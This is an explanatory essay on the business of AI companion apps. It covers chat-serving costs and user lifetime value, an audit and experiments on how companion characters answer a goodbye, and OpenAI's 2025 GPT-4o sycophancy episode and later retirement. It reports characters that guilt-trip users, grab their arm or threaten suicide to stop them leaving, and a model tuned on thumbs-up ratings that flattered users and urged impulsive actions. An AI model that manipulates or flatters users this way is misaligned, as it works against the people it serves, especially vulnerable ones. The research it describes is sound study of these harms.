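Other companion firms were growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps took in $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. In August, Character.AI's revenue was running at about $64 million a year, and it had employed 86 people. Chai, whose users also have long sessions, was taking in more with a much smaller staff. Chai's revenue doesn't show that it makes a profit, but heavy use evidently doesn't bankrupt every companion firm.

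### Why chat costs more to serve than a feed

A social media feed mostly delivers posts that already exist. When someone scrolls, a program ranks those posts and the company's servers send copies of the chosen ones, so the same video can go to a million people.

A chatbot has to produce a new reply for one person. The model generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires calculations with billions of stored numbers. It also has to process the earlier conversation. Engineers can save some of that work between messages, but the saved data takes up memory on expensive chips. A character that can draw on months of shared history, as it should under the attachment account, therefore tends to cost more to run than one that considers only the last few messages.

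Each reply is still very cheap. Sacra reports that Character.AI handled more than a billion queries a day, so $7 million a month comes to about a fortieth of a cent per query. The expense comes from the number of queries, since a person who chats for two hours can easily send a hundred messages.

Meta's accounts show roughly how large the difference is. In 2024 it reported $164.5 billion in revenue and $30.2 billion in "cost of revenue", which covers running its data centres and other expenses such as payments to partners. That is 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with Character.AI's $1.30 for computing alone. Part of the gap comes from Meta's higher advertising income. A chat app that could sell advertisements as well as Meta does might be profitable at Character.AI's costs.

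### What a user is worth

A subscription firm can estimate a user's lifetime value, meaning the total profit it expects before the user leaves:

**Lifetime value = (monthly price − cost per hour × hours per month) ÷ monthly churn**

The profit from an average subscriber over their whole subscription equals the monthly profit divided by churn, the share of subscribers who leave each month. If churn is 10%, the average subscriber stays for ten months. For a firm funded by advertisements, the calculation uses income per hour of use multiplied by monthly hours instead of the monthly price.

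In this example with invented numbers, two firms each spend $0.10 per hour of chat. One charges users $10 a month, and the other is free and earns $0.15 an hour from advertisements.

| Type of user | Hours a month | Monthly churn | Value with a subscription | Value with advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 20 | 10% | $80 | $10 |
| Heavy | 60 | 8% | $50 | $37.50 |
| Loyal | 20 | 5% | $160 | $20 |

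The heavy user chats for two hours a day, like Character.AI's average user. Those 60 hours a month cost the firm $6, which leaves it $4 of the subscription. The heavy user stays for 12.5 months on average, compared with ten for the casual user, but earns the firm only $50 in total, $30 less than the casual user. To close that gap, the heavy user's monthly churn would have to fall from 8% to 5%.

The advertising firm makes five cents on every hour of use, so it makes the most from the heavy user. It makes only about half as much from a loyal user who chats for 20 hours a month.

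On these numbers, a subscription firm profits most from users who are attached enough to stay but don't talk for long. Chai's rejection signal would suit such a firm well, because it raised retention without making conversations much longer. An advertising firm needs users to talk for many hours, and attachment helps it mainly by bringing them back.

The arithmetic does not show why loyal users stay, because someone who cannot bear to lose a character and someone who simply enjoys the conversations are each worth the same $160.

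### Cheaper computing and changed characters

The hypothetical $0.10 an hour is probably higher than Character.AI's real cost. If all 12 million monthly users had chatted for two hours every day, they would have used the app for 720 million hours a month, and computing would have cost about one cent an hour. If only a quarter of them had used it on a given day, the cost would have been about four cents an hour.

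If an hour of conversation costs the firm one cent, the subscription values in the table become $98 for the casual user, $117.50 for the heavy user and $196 for the loyal user. The heavy user is now worth more than the casual user, which is true whenever an hour costs less than about 4.5 cents. Falling costs therefore remove much of a subscription firm's reason to avoid long conversations. The loyal user is still worth more than the heavy user, but the firm no longer loses much by encouraging long hours as well as loyalty.

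Character.AI's engineers wrote in 2024 that they had cut the cost of serving chats by a factor of at least 33 since late 2022. According to Sacra, another change in January 2026 halved the cost per token.

But some savings change the product. Adams wrote that the company had moved to cheaper chips and begun adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own from scratch. The company also dropped several models that users liked. One user told 404 Media that the replacement felt "lobotomized" and generic. Replika's users had made similar complaints after the 2023 update.

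Whether such a saving is worthwhile depends on whether users or advertisers fund the firm. If a cheaper model cuts the invented cost from $0.10 to $0.05 an hour, the subscription firm's monthly profit on the loyal user rises from $8 to $9. The firm is still worse off if the new model is unpopular and churn rises from 5% to above about 5.6%. For the advertising firm, the profit on every hour doubles, so the change is worthwhile unless churn also doubles. The advertising firm can therefore tolerate a much larger rise in churn to save on computing.

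### Messages, data and investors

An app that charges by the message earns more from long sessions, as a slot machine does. Character.AI introduced in-app purchases in early 2026. In the example above, if users paid a hypothetical $0.30 per hour of messaging, the casual user would be worth $40, the loyal user $80 and the heavy user $150.

An hour of chat also produces data that a firm can use to train its models, as Chai did, or to choose advertisements. In *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, Rijo (2026) reported that the Character.AI assets for sale included users' chats and the company's accounts with advertising networks. More than 40 state attorneys general opposed the sale because of the privacy risk to children.

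Character.AI denies selling data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving with the platform so that adults can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that no under-18s' accounts will be transferred. But Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, noted that the original agreement's privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed.

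The sale price puts a rough upper limit on what the data was worth. The winning bidder is paying $24.7 million in cash for 21 million accounts, the app, the brand and the models, or a little under $1.20 per account. A bankruptcy sale under legal challenge is likely to produce a low price, and another company might be able to get more value from the same conversations. Even so, buyers did not treat the chats as valuable enough to make up for the losses.

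The formula also omits the cost of harm. The users most attached to a character may be the least likely to leave, but some are also the most vulnerable. If one of them comes to harm, the firm may face a lawsuit that costs far more than that user's subscription ever earned. The laws that followed the deaths add to this risk.

Investors can reward usage long before it is profitable. They valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, though its subscriptions were bringing in only about $7 million a year in early 2024. Google's deal then paid out investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Heavy use may well have been profitable for some early shareholders, although Google was paying for the engineers and their technology rather than for hours of chat.

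Later buyers placed less value on the audience. According to Yang, the company approached 28 potential buyers, and none wanted the whole business. The cash in the winning bid equals about $2 per monthly user and is less than five months of the company's revenue.

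## Companion apps' replies when users say goodbye

An extra minute of chat can earn a companion firm money or cost it money, depending on how the firm charges. A user who says goodbye wants to end the chat, so the character's reply is a useful test of the firm's incentives. A firm that sells memories should make the goodbye pleasant, if the peak–end rule holds. A firm that sells attention has a reason to delay the goodbye. A firm that depends on attachment can let the user leave, provided that they come back the next day.

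Julian De Freitas, who led the research on Replika's 2023 update, and two colleagues found that between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye to chatbots, depending on the data set, although they could have just closed the app. On some apps, more than half did so after a long conversation, according to Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). De Freitas told Harvard that a goodbye gives the app a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to leave, and that an app that makes money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" it.

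### An audit of six apps

In 2025 the team collected six apps' replies to goodbyes, 200 from each app. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read every reply and judged whether it put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

| App | Replies with emotional pressure, out of 200 | Share | Carried adverts at the time |
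|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | No |

The first five apps produced 374 such replies out of 1,000. Most often, the character suggested that the user was leaving too soon (128 replies). It also claimed to be hurt (79), pressed the user for an answer, as in "Why? Are you going somewhere?" (74), or hinted at something the user would miss, such as a new selfie (58). In other replies, the character stopped the user from going, for example by grabbing an arm (50), or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye (12). Some replies fit more than one category.

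The total therefore covers a wide range of replies. A human host who says "You're leaving already?" is usually being polite, and a reader who considers that harmless from a chatbot would arrive at a much lower total. But 5% of the thousand replies told users they could not leave, after only four exchanges.

Flourish is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to some public purpose besides profit. The researchers had predicted that it would not pressure users to stay, and it never did. This shows that a firm can build a companion that lets users leave without pressure. It is weaker evidence about the profit motive, because an app designed as a wellness coach would be unlikely to respond like a jealous partner under any business model.

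Advertising doesn't consistently predict the apps' rates either. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried adverts and had the highest rates, as the attention-economy account would predict. But Chai also carried adverts and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika, which relies mainly on subscriptions, had more than twice Chai's rate. Chai's figure may not be strictly comparable, however, because the researchers used different methods to reach the apps. They accessed Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest rates, through a programming interface. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random from the screen.

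### What the replies did to people's behaviour

To test whether such replies work, the team built a chatbot called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4 and paid 1,161 American adults $3 each to talk to it for 15 minutes. When the time was up, participants had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain farewell or with one of five kinds of pressure, using wording from the audit. Participants could then end the conversation with a prominent button or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

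| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Claim to be hurt ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
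| Curiosity hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Harvard reported that the tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is for messages, and the baseline was low. People who got a plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages, so at least three-quarters of them sent none. The curiosity hook added a little over three messages and 82 seconds. Chai says that its average session lasts 90 minutes, so 82 seconds would add about 1.5%. At Chai's revenue per minute, that extra time would bring in less than a tenth of a cent.

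The comparison also favours the hook, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while anybody might ask what the "one more thing" is. An innocent question, such as whether the user would be around tomorrow, could also have drawn replies. The experiment didn't include one, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving a conversation open.

Some people who kept typing still wanted to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after saying goodbye, and in about 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, sometimes even when openly pressured to stay. After Jessie's arm-grabbing reply, one participant suggested a later time, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another asked, "Are you threatening me?" Everyone in the sample who had received the curiosity hook responded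 with curiosity.

Participants also rated how angry, curious or guilty the reply had made them feel, and how much they expected to enjoy continuing. The team then used statistical tests to see which of these feelings explained the extra use. Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, but guilt and expected enjoyment did not explain any of the extra use. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words for all five kinds of pressure, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick reply and left.

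In a second experiment, the team tested whether the hook works only after a longer conversation. They randomly assigned 1,160 people, chosen to resemble the American population, to talk to the chatbot for 5 or 15 minutes and then gave them either the hook or a plain farewell. The hook worked about equally well after 5 minutes as after 15. It raised curiosity from roughly 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57.

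The hook neither raised nor lowered expected enjoyment, so these results don't show that people disliked the extra time, although they are sometimes read that way. The questions covered how pleasant it would be to continue, but not whether participants had enjoyed the conversation itself or remembered it fondly the next day.

### Which replies drive customers away?

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an invented app called Companiona, in which a user says goodbye and the character replies. They then rated whether they would consider giving up the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 60 when the character pressed for an answer, 70 when it claimed to be hurt and 74 when it tried to restrain the user. The suggestion that the user was leaving too soon (48) and the curiosity hook (43) made little difference.

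The hook therefore held people longest in one experiment and didn't put them off in another. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation, and that regulators may want to decide which imperceptible tactics are acceptable. His own data are a little less alarming, since participants rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, though they didn't hold it against the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the summary of a talk on the research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

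Even for a firm funded by advertising, coercive replies earn little compared with the revenue they put at risk. In the invented example used for Character.AI, such a firm makes five cents on an hour of chat, and a loyal user is worth $20. Restraint replies added 47 seconds of chat, worth about 0.07 cents. The firm would need some 30,000 delayed goodbyes to make up for losing one loyal user. A subscription firm would earn nothing from the extra 47 seconds and would still lose revenue if the subscriber left.

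### Would a seller of memories do this?

Pine and Gilmore tell firms to remove whatever spoils the theme, and a character that answers "goodbye" with a guilt trip spoils most themes. They also like customers to stay longer, but in their example the passenger in Iggy's taxi asked to go round the block again, while a user who says "I'm going to head off now" wants to leave.

The curiosity hook is easier to reconcile with their thesis. Television writers end episodes on cliffhangers, and viewers count this as part of the fun. People in the experiments expected to enjoy continuing just as much after the hook as after a plain farewell, and the hook did not make an app less appealing. Even a character who grabs the user's arm could be good staging if the user had chosen a possessive vampire. The strict version of the thesis therefore fails mainly when characters claim to be hurt or restrain the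 user and the theme does not call for it. About 63% of the replies from the five commercial apps put no pressure on the user.

The experiments provide little evidence about regular companion users. The participants were new to the app, were paid to take part, and left because the researchers told them to. The researchers followed them for only one session. Regular users might be more susceptible, or they might have learned to ignore a character's attempts to keep them talking. The ratings of the invented app measure what people think they would do, and many people who say they are "likely" to give up an app don't.

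A test over several weeks would show whether users who get these replies come back less often. Chai's 30-day experiment suggests they could, because fewer users came back when replies were chosen to keep them typing than when replies were chosen to avoid rejection. No experiment has yet measured what users remember of a conversation that ended with a plea to stay, which would matter most to Pine and Gilmore.

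The same data give the attachment account only limited support. Jessie's replies worked on people who had known the character for five minutes, so the tactic doesn't depend on a bond. A firm that depends on long relationships also has reason to avoid the coercive replies, because they raised people's intention to leave. Yet Replika, the clearest case of such a firm, pressured users in almost a third of its replies.

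### The urge to look after the character

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) has since proposed how a bond could make these replies more powerful. Attachment theory distinguishes people's motives for seeking comfort when they are distressed from their motives for giving comfort when someone else seems distressed. An AI companion ordinarily appeals to the wish for comfort, but a character that begs the user not to go also appeals to the wish to provide it. In what De Freitas calls a "double whammy", a user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and feels that they are abandoning someone in need.

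The idea that people will care for a machine that seems to need them is older than chatbots. Karpas traces it to the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle argued at the time that owners responded to the creature's needs even though they knew it understood nothing.

De Freitas cites the 2025 audit as direct evidence for his argument, but the audit shows only that apps send such pleas. The experiment on Jessie fits the argument badly. Of the five replies, "I exist solely for you" is the purest appeal to care, but it added the least time and made people less curious about what Jessie would say next. Guilt did not explain the effect of any of the replies.

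That may be because, as the researchers had expected, nobody feels responsible for a character after 15 minutes. De Freitas now predicts that a character's displays of distress will be better at keeping people from leaving if they are first made more attached to it, for instance through repeated conversations or by sharing personal details. He also predicts that feeling responsible for the character, in addition to getting comfort from it, will help explain why some users withdraw from other people. Neither prediction has been tested, so the argument remains a plausible hypothesis.

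Accounts from regular users make it more plausible. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user says the character "responds as though it is upset" when they announce they will be away for a while. Some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or spending time on offline relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites Replika users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a character by deleting it or leaving it idle. People with such feelings are more likely to write about them, so these accounts don't show how common the guilt is.

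If De Freitas is right, some people stay with a companion out of duty, which is different from fearing its loss. Replika's founder compares her product to a dog, and dogs also whine when their owners leave. But unlike a dog's whine, a companion's distress is designed by a company, which can remove it and keep the character's warmth, as De Freitas recommends.

The makers of the Tamagotchi let some of their creatures grow up, find a partner and move away if the owner had looked after them well. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that companion firms could give a similarly happy story to users who want to stop or cut down. This would also fit Pine and Gilmore's idea of the experience economy, since the customer would leave with a good last memory.

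### Characters that resist a break-up

Ending a relationship is a bigger step than saying goodnight. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI character, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The participants used products ranging from Replika and Character.AI to general assistants such as ChatGPT.

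One woman decided to delete her companion app after an exam because she no longer needed the support. She recalled that the character's farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later for the study, the character told her it had missed her. Another woman's character kept asking, morning after morning, whether she really loved him, and would not accept her assurances. A third was visiting her boyfriend in another city when her character sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

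In the most serious case, a character on Character.AI became insulting and possessive, then threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave it. The threat frightened her even though she knew the character was not a real person, and she has been afraid to try another AI relationship since.

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they act in the product's interest instead of their own. Their clearest example involving money came from a user of an app called BIMOBIMO. Her character would get angry and block her, and she had to win him back. The app limited free messages each day, and "when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast". After that she had to pay. The quarrel earns the firm money directly, as an extra spin does on a slot machine. A good experience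 would presumably involve fewer quarrels, unless the customer wanted the drama.

Some of Chen and Hiniker's other examples are much milder. A student's character sent him off to school with "Now go enjoy your day, okay?" and added that it wanted to hear about it that night. They count this as coaxing him back, but a kind parent might use the same words. When the woman with the exam told her character that she wanted to go out and talk to people, it agreed that this might be good for her and reminded her that it would always be there.

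The study can't show how often characters resist a break-up, because it had only 16 participants, some had already posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which excerpts to share. It is more useful for showing how months of such behaviour can feel to someone who cares about the character, which the experiments on Jessie could not do.

### Did the firms intend it?

Chen and Hiniker write that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but interviews with users can't establish what a firm designed. Their worst case also suggests a source other than the firm's design. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book.

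Such scripts are common. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) notes that Character.AI's catalogue includes "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully". In its tests of a plain "Boyfriend" and an "Arranged Girlfriend" from the same catalogue, the most common emotional tones were neutral (47% of replies) and caring (15%). The farewell audit drew popular characters at random, so its sample could easily have included a few that their creators had written to be clingy. But this doesn't explain the results for Replika, which offers a single companion that the company controls and which pressured users slightly more often than Character.AI did.

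These replies could also come from the underlying language models, which learned from novels and scripts in which lovers plead with each other to stay. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four general-purpose models, none built as a companion, on 368 emotionally loaded prompts. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

Models differ greatly, though. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions, with a simulated user trying to draw out harmful behaviour such as manipulation and control. The average share of conversations that turned harmful ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43% for Qwen3-32B. Across the ten models, it rose from 10% after one exchange to 28% after seven, so an audit that stops after four exchanges may miss many harmful conversations. A firm that never asked for a clingy character could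 still get one if it chose a cheap model and didn't test it.

Training for engagement could also produce clingy farewells. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after one in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. This is only a correlation, and people with more free time may be more inclined to flirt. But a reward model trained on conversation length would still pick up the pattern, even if nobody at the firm wrote instructions about loneliness. Chai once trained on such a signal, yet it had the lowest rate of clingy farewells among the five apps. This suggests that the signal doesn't inevitably produce them, or that the company's later methods had diluted it.

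The evidence of intent is strongest for XiaoIce, whose developers published scoring rules that penalised replies likely to end a conversation. No comparable document is known for the apps in the farewell audit. De Freitas and his colleagues left open whether the replies came from training, developers' instructions or some side effect, and whether the designers knew about them.

Some researchers think intent matters less than it seems. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that firms deliberately choose some features, such as a warm manner, while others, such as flattery, may emerge from training, but that the effects on vulnerable users are foreseeable either way. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that humanlike cues have become so normal in the industry that designers may not see them as an ethical problem.

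Intent may matter in court and under bans on obstructing a user's exit, but firms have had less excuse for ignorance since Harvard publicised the findings in September 2025. De Freitas advised companies then to reconsider the tactics, or at least to consider "only using some of them rather than others". Two months later, most characters in Rauh and colleagues' audit still responded to a planned cancellation with sadness or questions.

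The apps' replies are nearly as awkward for Pine and Gilmore's thesis if they result from carelessness as if they were intended. Pine and Gilmore praise companies that script even the host's greeting at a theme restaurant, and a company that staged its product that carefully would know how its characters say goodbye.

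## GPT-4o: attachment to a general assistant

People use ChatGPT to write emails, fix code and plan meals, and OpenAI does not sell it mainly as a companion. If users grow attached to it anyway, attachment doesn't depend on a company trying to sell a relationship. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025. When OpenAI removed it, some users wrote about the loss much as Replika users had written when their companions changed.

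### How thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery

A chatbot is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously sycophantic. As a joke, somebody asked for its opinion of a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot thought the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

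The same post explains how this happened. OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reward correct answers, while others reward safe answers or ones that users like, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

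In this example with invented numbers, a user shows the model a weak business plan:

| Reply | Primary signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favours the honest reply when ratings make up less than a third of the total and praise when they make up more, even though nobody at the company asked for flattery.

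Users rate a reply moments after reading it, before they can know whether the advice was good. OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on such short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. A thumbs-down may be safer to learn from, since it usually means something went wrong. Chai had also got better results from teaching its reward model to avoid low ratings than to seek high ones.

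But thumbs-up ratings can't be the whole explanation. Researchers had already trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two slightly different answers, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it went back to a late-March version that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had the problem.

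### What OpenAI's tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI gave several candidate versions to small groups of users. Users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and its praise was excessive.

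OpenAI describes the events more mildly but agrees on the main point. Some expert testers had found the model "slightly off", but the company released it because users in the trial liked it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although it had published guidelines against flattering people. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Oddly, people in the trial liked a model that the public ridiculed within two days. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have had different tastes. Flattery may also be pleasant at first but grating by the fiftieth reply, which a comparison of single replies would not show.

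OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the March version on the Monday. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, block releases over personality problems even when the user data looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

The Model Behavior team's work was the closest at OpenAI to that of the experience stagers Pine and Gilmore describe. Over several years, the team had changed ChatGPT's voice from a prudent robot's to a warm friend's. Its members were the ones who objected in April, but OpenAI overruled them because of the usage figures.

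### The removal of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. OpenAI gave no notice period, and old chats with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5, as Willison (2025) recorded that day.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from users whose workflows had broken, but also from people who felt bereft. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one of them credited GPT-4o with helping "through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning".

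*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, including 6% that did both. About two-thirds did neither. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters felt but are weak evidence about ordinary users.

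Some protesters tied a named character to the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another compared the switch to "meeting a new person". These users could still read and continue their old conversations, but they missed the way the character responded, so stored history alone can't explain the attachment. One user, who pointed out that "a lot of smart people are assholes", found little consolation in GPT-5's greater ability.

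Users' resentment at having no choice seems to have been separate from their grief. Lai found language about rights in 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice and in 15% of the others, while language about grief was about equally common in both groups. People would probably have felt some of the same anger at the forced removal of any tool they relied on.

Within days Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the reversal to cancelled subscriptions. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave a different explanation on The Verge's Decoder podcast (Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*). He said overall usage was growing, but a good product has to serve its most demanding users as well as the average one. He had expected people to come "for a product, not a set of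 models", and was surprised by how strongly people felt about one model.

By 12 August, GPT-4o was available on every paid plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists the cheapest plan at $20 a month. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again.

### The retirement of February 2026

Turley told Heath that OpenAI needed to learn whether people wanted GPT-4o itself or only some of its qualities, such as warmth. This is the difference between attachment and a taste for a certain kind of experience. A warmer GPT-5 would satisfy users who liked warmth in general, but someone attached to Rui would still want Rui.

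OpenAI tried to offer a substitute for GPT-4o by making GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 friendlier and letting users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Estimates of how many people that was vary widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, took 0.1% of an assumed 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* applied the same percentage to more than 800 million weekly users and got 800,000. The figure of 100 million looks low, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each day, so a few hundred thousand is a reasonable guess.

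The 0.1% figure also understates the model's appeal. Only subscribers could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat, as To Vima explains. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even so, most subscribers evidently did not keep using GPT-4o, so the attachment was intense but uncommon.

The protest was bigger than the one in August. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, from 6,270 accounts and in 38 languages, and activity peaked around the retirement. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, cried at the news. He told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, said her AI character, Jayce,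 made her feel understood and more confident.

About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a reason for keeping the model:

| Reason given | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way it wrote and responded | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
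| Personal help and a shared history | 11% |

A post could give two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Only 2% of interpretable posts discussed where to go next, which fits the attachment account's claim that substitutes do not help. Its other claim, that shared history ties users to a character, has weaker support because history ranked last and style ranked second. The shares are approximate because Wu used a small AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. Accounts posted about ten times on average, so a few dedicated campaigners could shift the figures.

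Some users tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's developer API, where GPT-4o remained available. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the version that matched the one in ChatGPT, and the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. Users who accepted GPT-5.1 as a friendlier replacement soon lost that too. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

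OpenAI wrote that losing access to GPT-4o would be "frustrating for some users". The experience-economy thesis predicts only frustration, but Estrella and other protesters described bereavement.

OpenAI publicly attributed GPT-4o's withdrawal to low usage and better alternatives. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also said internally that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 paper on the protest, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to fight its withdrawal. Protests in August 2025 kept GPT-4o running for another six months.

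### What OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) three days before it first removed GPT-4o. In it, the company said it does not measure success by "time spent or clicks" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. Turley told Heath that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximise people's time, because "if you like it, you subscribe". He said that users calling ChatGPT their only friend was a side effect and did not feel like something he had wanted to build.

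OpenAI also says in the statement that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It hopes satisfied users will subscribe "for the long haul".

Reporting on the company's internal targets is mostly consistent with this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, and that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned had become an important measure. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that colleagues credited it with big jumps in daily use.

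So OpenAI's denial about time spent and the reports of usage targets can both be true. A subscription business would be expected to measure retention, and Chai's experiment showed that retention can rise with hardly any increase in conversation length. But retention doesn't prove that a product is useful. A user who opens ChatGPT every morning because it solved yesterday's problem counts the same as one who cannot bear to miss a day with Rui.

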